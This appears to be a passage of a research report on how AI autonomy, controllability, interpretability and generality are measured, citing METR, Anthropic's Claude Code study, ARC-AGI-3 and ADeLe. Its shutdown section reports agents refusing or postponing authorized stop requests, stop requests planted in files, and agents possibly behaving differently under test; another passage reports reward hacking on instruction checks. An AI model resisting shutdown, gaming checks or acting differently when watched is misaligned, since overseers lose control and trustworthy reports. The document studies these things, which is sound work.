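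METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work, because they are self-contained and software can check the answers. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for an experienced employee. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when software checks it. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

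Recent figures from AI companies suggest that the difference is large. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, which would put their 50% horizon closer to three hours than to a week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that METR-style estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam converted the models' scores on other benchmarks into time horizons instead of using METR's own measurements, but they are consistent with METR's finding about work that people judge as a whole. A time horizon is good evidence of what an agent can finish alone when the task is clear and the answer is checkable, but much weaker evidence of how well it would do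 ordinary office work.

### How long agents work alone in practice

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, studied how people actually use its coding agent, Claude Code. The study timed each turn, which starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people went back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

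Anthropic calls the length of a turn an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A more capable model may do the same work faster, and sub-agents working in parallel also shorten turns, while more ambitious requests lengthen them. Anthropic also sells a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. It would cut a 40-minute turn spent entirely on generating output to 16 minutes, with no more involvement from the user. The mix of users changes too, so a longer turn in January may come from a different kind of customer.

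Approvals and interruptions are more direct evidence of what people do. By default, Claude Code users must approve each action, but they can switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which would need more correction.

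How autonomously an agent works also depends on how often it stops to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Two users with identical settings could therefore get different amounts of unassisted work from the same agent, depending on how complex their tasks were.

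Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its best evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so something other than capability must have been changing. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks also doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

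A comparison with METR's results adds little evidence for the same conclusion, though it seems to support it. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. As Anthropic points out, METR's figure is how long the task would take a human, while a turn's length is how long the agent ran. An agent that works six times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 50 minutes, so this difference in what is measured could explain most of the gap.

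### Two agents, three rankings

Suppose a company uses one agent to pay invoices and another to write software. The invoice agent may pay any bill with a matching order number, but a clerk must approve the rest. The coding agent must show its plan to a developer and consult her as it works. The figures below are invented, but they use the kinds of measures described above.

| | Invoice agent | Coding agent |
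|---|---|---|
| Permission: Feng and colleagues' level | 4 | 3 |
| Capability: 50% time horizon | 15 minutes | 8 hours |
| Use: median time between human inputs | 3 minutes | 20 minutes |

The invoice agent ranks first on permission, and the coding agent ranks first on capability and use. The invoice agent is behind on use because many suppliers forget the order number, so it often has to wait for the clerk. After the suppliers switch to a form that requires an order number, the invoice agent works for five hours overnight without human input and moves ahead on use, even though its permissions and model haven't changed.

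With a single autonomy axis, either agent could rank first, depending on which quantity the assessor had in mind. Averaging the three quantities wouldn't solve the problem, because they inform different decisions. A security team that wants to limit the damage from a mistake needs to know what the agent is permitted to do, while a manager deciding whether to give it a harder job needs to know how capable it is.

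### Levels and the human's role

Critics of autonomy levels object that a single number doesn't show what the human does. Porter and colleagues say that levels combine characteristics arbitrarily, so systems that work quite differently can get the same number. The public also often misunderstands what the levels mean. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways to find information. Both have a human in the loop, but the first agent needs that human much more often.

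Anthropic's findings add to the objection. When an experienced user turns on automatic approval, she moves from approver towards observer, which raises the agent's autonomy level. But experienced users also interrupt more often. Someone who saw only the higher level might assume she had stopped paying attention.

Defenders can reply that levels are tools for designing systems. Porter and colleagues accept that levels have long helped people from different fields plan what to build next and discuss how to divide work between humans and machines. Feng and colleagues' levels also make the human's role explicit, and each comes with questions for the developer, such as how the user can take over a task smoothly (level 2) and when the agent should consult the user (level 3).

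The reply is convincing for a developer, who chooses a level and then settles the details the number omits. It is less convincing for a buyer or regulator who compares finished products and sees only the number. Anthropic advises against rules that require a human to approve every action, because they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It would rather have regulators focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" for agents, and suggest tests in which a user works alongside the agent. Such a test could record how often the agent needed help and whether the user could give it.

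## How controllability and interpretability are scored and measured

Suppose a company has an agent that answers customers' emails. A manager might tell it to keep every reply under 100 words, ask for a slightly warmer tone, order it to stop halfway through a batch, or have an employee read its replies before they go out. Researchers test these four kinds of control separately because an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

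### Following instructions

An instruction-following test gives a model explicit requirements and checks whether its output meets them. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads the requirements over a conversation, as real users often do. Its 1,245 program-checked tasks have four to ten user turns and one to three requirements, such as using a keyword a given number of times. A model passes a task only if its final response meets every requirement. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%.

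Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 could solve it in at least one of eight attempts, so the low scores don't come from impossible requests. Most of the difficulty comes from combining requirements. With three requirements, most models passed only about a third as often as with one. Longer conversations made no detectable difference, so the models weren't simply forgetting what the user said earlier.

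Another 1,471 tasks have requirements that programs mostly can't check, such as keeping up a persona. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on these, but it had written the tasks, produced the responses used to decide which tasks to keep, and served as one of the three judges. Changing the judge moved scores by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the models' order, so the judging alone probably doesn't explain Claude Opus 4.6's lead, though the choice of tasks might.

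Checking requirements by program also has limits. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning to follow instructions tend to satisfy the requirements while answering the request poorly. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that following an instruction such as "read each file individually" leaves no trace in the output. A word counter can confirm that the email agent kept to 100 words, but not that it read the customer's earlier messages.

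### Steering towards a chosen behaviour

Steerability is how precisely a user can move a model's behaviour in one direction without changing anything else. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) asked models to rewrite each of 64 texts in 32 ways, for a total of 2,048 requests. Fixed formulas scored every text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request called for changes to three of these properties and left the fourth alone.

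The four scores make each text a point in space. If $z_0$ is the original text, $z^*$ is what the user asked for and $\hat z$ is what the model wrote, the steering error is the distance $\lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$. Chang and colleagues split it into miscalibration, which means going too far or not far enough in the requested direction, and side effects, which are changes that nobody requested:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{error along the requested direction}}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert} \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\text{error at right angles to it}}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}$$

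For example, suppose a user asks for a text that is 0.4 harder to read and equally formal, and the model raises both difficulty and formality by 0.3. The steering error is about 0.32, the miscalibration is 0.25 and the side-effect score is about 0.71.

Llama 3.3 70B had a median side-effect score of 0.72, so its typical rewrite changed the text about as much in unrequested ways as in the requested direction. It did worse when a request went against the usual pattern of English, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. Its median steering error was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for random guessing. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures don't describe current models.

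Measuring the two errors separately is still useful because reducing one can increase the other. When Chang and colleagues trained a small model only to avoid side effects, its average side-effect score fell from 0.147 to 0.025, but its miscalibration rose from 0.99 to 1.46. Even before this training, the model copied the original text unchanged in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects because nothing in the text changes.

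### Accepting shutdown

A shutdown test checks whether an agent stops when an authorized person tells it to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents working on software tasks. They tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three datasets, with six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator.

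In 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of trials on the three datasets, agents kept working, postponed the shutdown or refused it. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did so in at most 0.3% of trials on any dataset. Qwen 3.8 27B did so in 0.9% of trials on one set of programming tasks but 11.7% on a set of command-line tasks, so testing only on the first set would have made it look about as compliant as most of the other models.

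A controllable agent should also ignore stop requests from people with no authority over it. Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and planted stop requests in files that the agents read as part of their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. But without the signature check, Fable 5 also did not comply with 23.0% of genuine requests on the command-line tasks, and Qwen with 47.5%. A high rate of stopping is therefore good evidence of controllability only if the agent can tell who is asking.

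The test covers only what an agent does after a request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so the compliance researchers observe may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Supervision by a person

A supervision test measures whether a person working with a system notices and fixes its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made a visible check fail in two others, and had a silent fault that the check missed in the remaining two.

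Of the 71 silent faults with usable results, participants fixed 28. They seldom realized when they had missed one, and in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

These results depend heavily on the people and the tasks. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The rate also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A supervision score therefore reflects the supervisors and the tasks as well as the agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and proxy measures, so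 the rates may be quite different in a real workplace.

Another approach is to measure how much supervision a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. A buyer comparing only accuracy would consider them equal, even though the first needs about a third more review.

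### One ladder or two axes

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation form a single scale, on which more automation means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) puts automation and human control on separate axes and argues that good design can often achieve high levels of both.

One of his examples is pain relief after surgery. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control for the patient. A machine that chooses doses from sensor readings is more automated but gives the patient no more control. A trigger that the patient squeezes, with a lockout to prevent overdoses, increases control with little added automation. A device could also let the patient ask for more while sensors and machine learning work out a safe dose, which would combine high automation with high control.

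Shneiderman doesn't want every product to be high on both axes. An airbag has to act too fast for anyone to control it, and people who play the piano want to play it themselves. He also warns against too much automation, citing Boeing, which left an automatic system on the 737 MAX out of the user manual and didn't train pilots to override it. Too much human control, in turn, lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a later account of his framework, treats over-automation and over-control as separate failures with separate risks, a distinction that a single scale can't represent.

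Experience with AI agents gives the ladder some support. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems have become harder to oversee as they have become more capable. Reviewing an agent's outputs doesn't reliably catch its errors, so people have to supervise the agent while it works.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Shneiderman uses "automation" to mean how much of the work the machine does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy so that more of it means less outside control, which makes that relationship true by definition. A lift does nearly all the work of moving people between floors but waits for someone to press a button, so it is highly automated without being very autonomous.

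Whether automation reduces control in a particular product is a question that a company can test. Shneiderman himself calls for objective measures of both, tied to particular tasks. For example, the maker of a coding agent could build one version that asks before every edit and another that finishes the job, then shows its test results and offers an undo button. It could give both versions to similar groups of developers, plant the same silent faults in each, and record:

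- how much of the work the agent does without help
- how many faults the developers fix
- how quickly they can stop the agent or reverse what it did

If the second version automates more of the work, yet its users fix at least as many faults and can stop or reverse it just as quickly, the ladder is wrong for that product. If its users do worse, the ladder fits those two designs, but a third might still avoid the trade-off, because Shneiderman claims only that high automation and high human control are possible together. Each well-made design that failed would strengthen the case for the ladder.

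Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment offers a little evidence for Shneiderman's view. The agent did the same share of the work whether its fault was silent or visible, and participants readily noticed visible faults, so better information seems to have restored control without reducing automation. However, participants couldn't finish a task until the check passed, which more or less forced them to respond.

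### Four kinds of interpretability

Most of the concepts for interpretability come from two papers. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that the word covers several different properties, and distinguishes models that are themselves transparent from explanations added afterwards. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, and sets out ways to test it.

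Lipton's strictest version of transparency requires that a person could work through a model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. The type of model doesn't guarantee this. A short decision tree passes, but a tree with thousands of branches may be harder to follow than a small neural network.

An after-the-fact explanation describes a model's output without changing the model, for example by listing the words that counted most against a loan application. Lipton warns that such an explanation can be plausible but misleading, so a test has to check both whether it helps people and whether it is true of the model.

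Researchers can also study a model's internal workings, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They look for the parts of the network that produce a behaviour, then change those parts and check whether the behaviour changes as they predicted.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The text is easy to read, but it may leave out what led to the answer. One test is to add a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it. When agents failed to comply with shutdown requests on one of Biyani and colleagues' programming datasets, 52% of the responses gave no justification, and the researchers caution that the reasons given in the rest don't establish the agents' motives.

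Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three ways to evaluate interpretability. In the first, experts use the explanations in their real work. In the second, ordinary people use them in a simplified task, such as predicting what the model will do. The third and least expensive way uses a computed measure instead of people, such as the depth of a decision tree, but it needs separate evidence that the measure reflects how well people understand the model.

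Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, turn the prediction task into a score:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

If people predict a model's behaviour correctly 60% of the time without an explanation and 75% of the time with one, the explanation improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting such tests alongside four other properties: whether the importance scores a method gives to parts of a model match those parts' real effects, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether repeating the analysis gives the same explanation, and whether the parts it names cause the behaviour. They acknowledge that human studies are slow and expensive, and that an explanation may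 be clear to interpretability researchers but not to a doctor.

### What interpretability benchmarks score

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability with two leaderboards. The first is for methods that find a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a particular task. To check a proposed circuit $C$, the researchers replace the activity everywhere else in the network with its activity on a different input, and calculate how much of the original behaviour survives:

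$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another. It is $m(N)$ for the intact network, $m(C)$ when only the circuit is intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ when nothing is intact. If $f$ is 1, the circuit accounts for the full preference. One of the benchmark's scores is the average gap between $f$ and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best. On a task that involves completing sentences with the right name, the best methods scored 0.01 on Llama 3.1 8B, while random circuits scored 0.74.

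The second leaderboard is for methods that locate a concept inside a network, such as the carried 1 in an addition. If a method has found where the network stores whether there is a 1 to carry, copying that activity from 30 + 47, which has no carry, into 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. Mueller and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a network's activity into readable pieces, were no better for this purpose than the network's raw neurons.

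Both leaderboards rank methods of analysis, using a fixed set of language models as test material. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which entrants submit circuits or importance scores on one track and a way of locating concepts on the other.

The type of method that performed best overall located the carried 1 with 54% accuracy in Llama 3.1 and 31% in Gemma 2, but this gap doesn't establish that Llama is more interpretable. Gemma 2 processes numbers one digit at a time and might add them in some other way, in which case there may be no carried 1 to find. A low score can mean that the model is hard to understand, that the method is weak or that the researchers guessed the wrong procedure.

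Some benchmarks with "controllability" in their descriptions have the same emphasis. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of steering three small models towards a given personality, sentiment or style, and scored the results from 0 to 4. With a three-example prompt, the models' average scores ranged only from 3.12 to 3.35, but the average for one of them, Gemma 2 9B, ranged from 1.11 to 3.12 depending on the steering method. The benchmark therefore mostly measures the quality of the method.

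To score systems on interpretability, researchers would have to keep the method, readers and tasks the same and change only the system. They would also need methods that work on the systems people want to rank. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks use simple or synthetic settings, which limits what they reveal about frontier models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assesses four common families of methods and finds that none is yet falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour all at once. An interpretability score for a frontier agent would currently depend as much on the state of these methods as on the agent.

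### Which end of the axis is higher

People usually consider more autonomous systems more sophisticated. Controllability and interpretability are also desirable, but even a very simple program can be fully controllable and interpretable. Shneiderman uses a basic thermostat as an example of good control because residents can see the temperature, change the setting and hear the heating respond. Anyone can also understand all of its logic, which is to turn the heating on when the room is colder than the setting.

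The levels below are invented, on scales from 0 to 5:

| Axis | Thermostat | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 4 |
| Generality | 1 | 4 |
| Goal complexity | 1 | 3 |
| Controllability | 5 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

If the total measures sophistication, the thermostat is as sophisticated as an agent that can write software. Reversing the last two axes, so that less control and less clarity earn more points, gives the thermostat 4 and the agent 18. That order looks more sensible, but an agent would then gain points for sophistication by ignoring its stop button. INSYTE's axes for independence from intervention and oversight are already scored this way, so adding them to a total would have the same effect.

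Controllability tends to require capability when it means following instructions, but not when it means being able to be switched off. A thermostat would pass every shutdown test because it stops when someone switches it off, but it would score zero on ComplexIF because it can't read a request.

Instead of adding up scores on such axes, an assessor can check whether the scores fit together. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed eighteen senior practitioners and drew up eight five-level axes for organisations that develop software with AI. The axes include how much authority the AI has, how closely people oversee it and how well they can trace and understand its work. Bosch and colleagues say that higher levels aren't inherently better. They hypothesise that trustworthiness depends on how well the other axes match the AI's authority, but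 leave this for later studies to test. On this view, the same low level of traceability may be harmless in a tool that suggests variable names but dangerous in an agent that can change a bank's payment system.

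## How generalisation and generality are measured

Generality is how many kinds of task a system can handle, and generalisation is how well it does on cases unlike those it was trained on. AlphaGo generalises within Go, because it plays well from board positions that nobody has reached before, but it has almost no generality.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could write software, translate and discuss medicine, yet it scored 0.43% on a set of simple games whose rules it had to discover for itself, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had earlier found that people could solve every game. It reviewed 160 recordings of the two models and found that one common failure was to see correctly what a single action did but misunderstand the game as a whole.

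### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The test grew out of work by the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it had and the difficulty of the generalisation. He argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough hand-written rules or training data. A chess program that has learned from a hundred million games may beat a person who has played a hundred, but the person has learned more from each game.

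Without its weights and sums, Chollet's formula is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\;\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the useful knowledge a system has before it starts a task, and experience is the useful information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that training does not already supply. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest possible computer program, which no general method can find. His ARC-AGI series of tests is a practical substitute.

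The first two versions consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas, such as objects and counting, so people and machines should bring similar priors to them. Giving only a few examples limits the solver's experience.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. Systems score highly by finishing levels in few actions, so a program that tries everything until something works does badly.

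### Results on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. At a low reasoning-effort setting, Astra scored 98.0% with the adapter and 17.5% without it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9% and describes the benchmark as saturated, which is true only with the adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, also with an adapter.

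The scaffold's effect also makes GPT-5.5 a slightly weaker example, since a better scaffold might have raised its score. But a model can do well on these games with only its own notes, as Astra did when it scored 62.7%.

With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure, it learns the games more efficiently than people do. But counting actions captures only the experience a system gains during a game, and the denominator of Chollet's formula also includes what the system learned in training. If Astra had practised on thousands of similar games, it would need fewer actions without being any more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

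Engineers can also build knowledge of the format into the scaffold. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on an open-source model that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. The system tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary design choices, not to any one component. The score therefore partly reflects the designers' decisions about how the system should approach an unfamiliar game.

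ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The organisation's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. They also test one broad kind of task, so even a perfect score is evidence of generalisation but little evidence of generality.

### ADeLe: describing what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to cover both properties at once. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates questions and models on the same scales, so that evaluators can compare a model's abilities with those required to answer a new question. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026.

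The method starts with 18 rubrics, each describing six levels of demand from 0 (none) to 5 or above, with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy sums that all have to be right are harder than one, though they need no more mathematics. A nineteenth number records how difficult the answer is to guess.

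GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, reasoning about each one and choosing a level on each of the 18 scales. In one puzzle from psychology, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look. This puzzle might get a 4 for modelling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues then run a model on the questions and, for each ability, plot its success rate against the level of demand. To see the effect of scientific knowledge at level 4, for example, they use only questions on which no other demand is above 4. They fit a logistic curve to the success rates, and the model's ability is roughly the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences, so it should usually succeed at level 3 and usually fail at level 6.

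Unlike a percentage, Llama's ability score doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If the researchers added 500 copies of each level 5 question, that figure would fall below 40%, but the ability score would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same.

The 18 abilities form the model's profile. If a model had abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demanded 0, 4, 1 and 0, it would probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Among the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the larger ones knew more. Those trained to reason at length did better at logic, mathematics and modelling other minds, though only about 300 questions tested the last of these.

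Ability estimates above 5 are less certain because the scales have few questions at those levels. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point to every curve that assumes zero success at level 20, and give it half the total weight. When a model still answers many level 5 questions correctly, its estimate partly reflects this assumption.

Rating the questions also shows what benchmarks measure. In a 2026 article defending the method, the ADeLe Team compares the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with those they actually measure. For nine of the 14, the two sets do not overlap. A score on a "reasoning" benchmark may therefore depend on knowledge as much as on reasoning, and adding more such benchmarks would not necessarily make an assessment more general.

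### Checking the ratings against people

Five people checked GPT-4o's ratings. They rated 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three people on each question. They then met to discuss any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote. Zhou and colleagues measure agreement with an index that compares the variance of the ratings with the variance that random ratings would have:

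$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{random}}}$$

Before the meeting, agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied science to 0.94 for natural science and verbal expression. Researchers usually consider values above 0.7 good.

However, the index can be high even when raters rarely agree exactly. With six levels, random ratings have a variance of about 2.92, so two raters who differed by exactly one level on every question would still get 0.83. The check is good evidence that GPT-4o rarely makes large errors, but not that it usually picks the right level. All five raters helped write the paper, and even they sometimes couldn't explain their own ratings afterwards. People who knew the rubrics only from reading them might agree less.

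### Predicting success on new questions

A better test of the scales is whether they help predict what a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the question's 19 numbers. They compared these programs with one that used a numerical summary of the question's words and with a Llama model they had trained to make the prediction by reading the question.

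They report the results as AUROC. This is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Basis of the prediction | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
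| Trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the demand levels are no better than the trained Llama model's on familiar tasks, but they are better on unfamiliar ones. The predicted probabilities are also fairly accurate, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, says the method predicts performance with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is a different measure from accuracy. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have an accuracy of 71% but an AUROC of 0.5.

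GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, perhaps because it had rated the questions itself and its difficulty ratings matched its own weaknesses. But Llama 3.1 405B was almost as predictable, at 0.87, so this effect is probably small. Reasoning models were harder to predict on new benchmarks. The figure for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell only to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and to benchmarks whose demands barely overlap. Current models are much stronger than o1, so the shortage would be worse for them.

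These predictions support the demand scales more directly than the ability profiles. The program learned from each model's successes and failures at different demand levels, and never used the model's 18 abilities. Zhou and colleagues can also predict success by comparing abilities with demands, but they recommend the trained program. They found that six of the scales predicted about as well as the full set, so a profile with 18 entries may describe a model in more detail than is needed to predict its success.

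### Why Zhou and colleagues want ratio scales

A ratio scale has a true zero and equal steps, so it makes sense to call one value twice another. Celsius has equal steps but no true zero. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, whereas ratios of temperatures in kelvin are meaningful. Zhou and colleagues want a level 6 question to be twice as demanding as a level 3 one. They also want the same level to be comparable across scales, and to be able to add higher levels as models improve without changing the old scores.

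A rule of thumb based on education statistics is meant to space the levels evenly. About one person in ten should be able to answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question, and so on. If the rubrics follow this rule, each level is ten times as selective as the one below it.

The rule supports equal steps better than it supports ratios. A level 2 question is one tenfold step away from a question that everyone can answer, and a level 4 question is three steps away. By that count, level 4 is three times as demanding as level 2, not twice. Zhou and colleagues reasonably put their zero at "no demand" instead, but the population figures therefore don't establish the ratios. They also didn't check the proportions by giving the questions to large samples of people. For now, the rubrics only approximate the ratio scale they were designed to provide.

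### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Unlike ADeLe, which compares models with questions, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) compares them with people. Its framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these.

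An assessor would give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The system's profile would then show the percentage of people it outperforms on each faculty. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by contrast, adds its category scores into one total.

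Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real-world settings. Most people would not meet this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten. People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on the others, so the real proportion would be larger, but still a minority. Once a system outscores everyone in the sample, its percentile can't show by how much.

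The framework applies to whole systems, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. If a system can search the internet, for example, a history quiz no longer measures its memory. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer but still doesn't isolate memory.

Most of the tests did not exist when Google DeepMind published the framework. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and noted that many good benchmarks were public, so systems could memorise them. They were working with academics to build private ones. The three profiles in their paper describe imaginary systems.

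### Deciding what is new to a model

A test of generalisation needs cases unlike the training data, but developers rarely publish that data, so outsiders can't tell which cases qualify. The private tests that Burnell and colleagues propose partly solve this problem by preventing a model from memorising the exact questions. But a developer could still train the model on thousands of similar questions, and the test would then differ from the training data only in its details.

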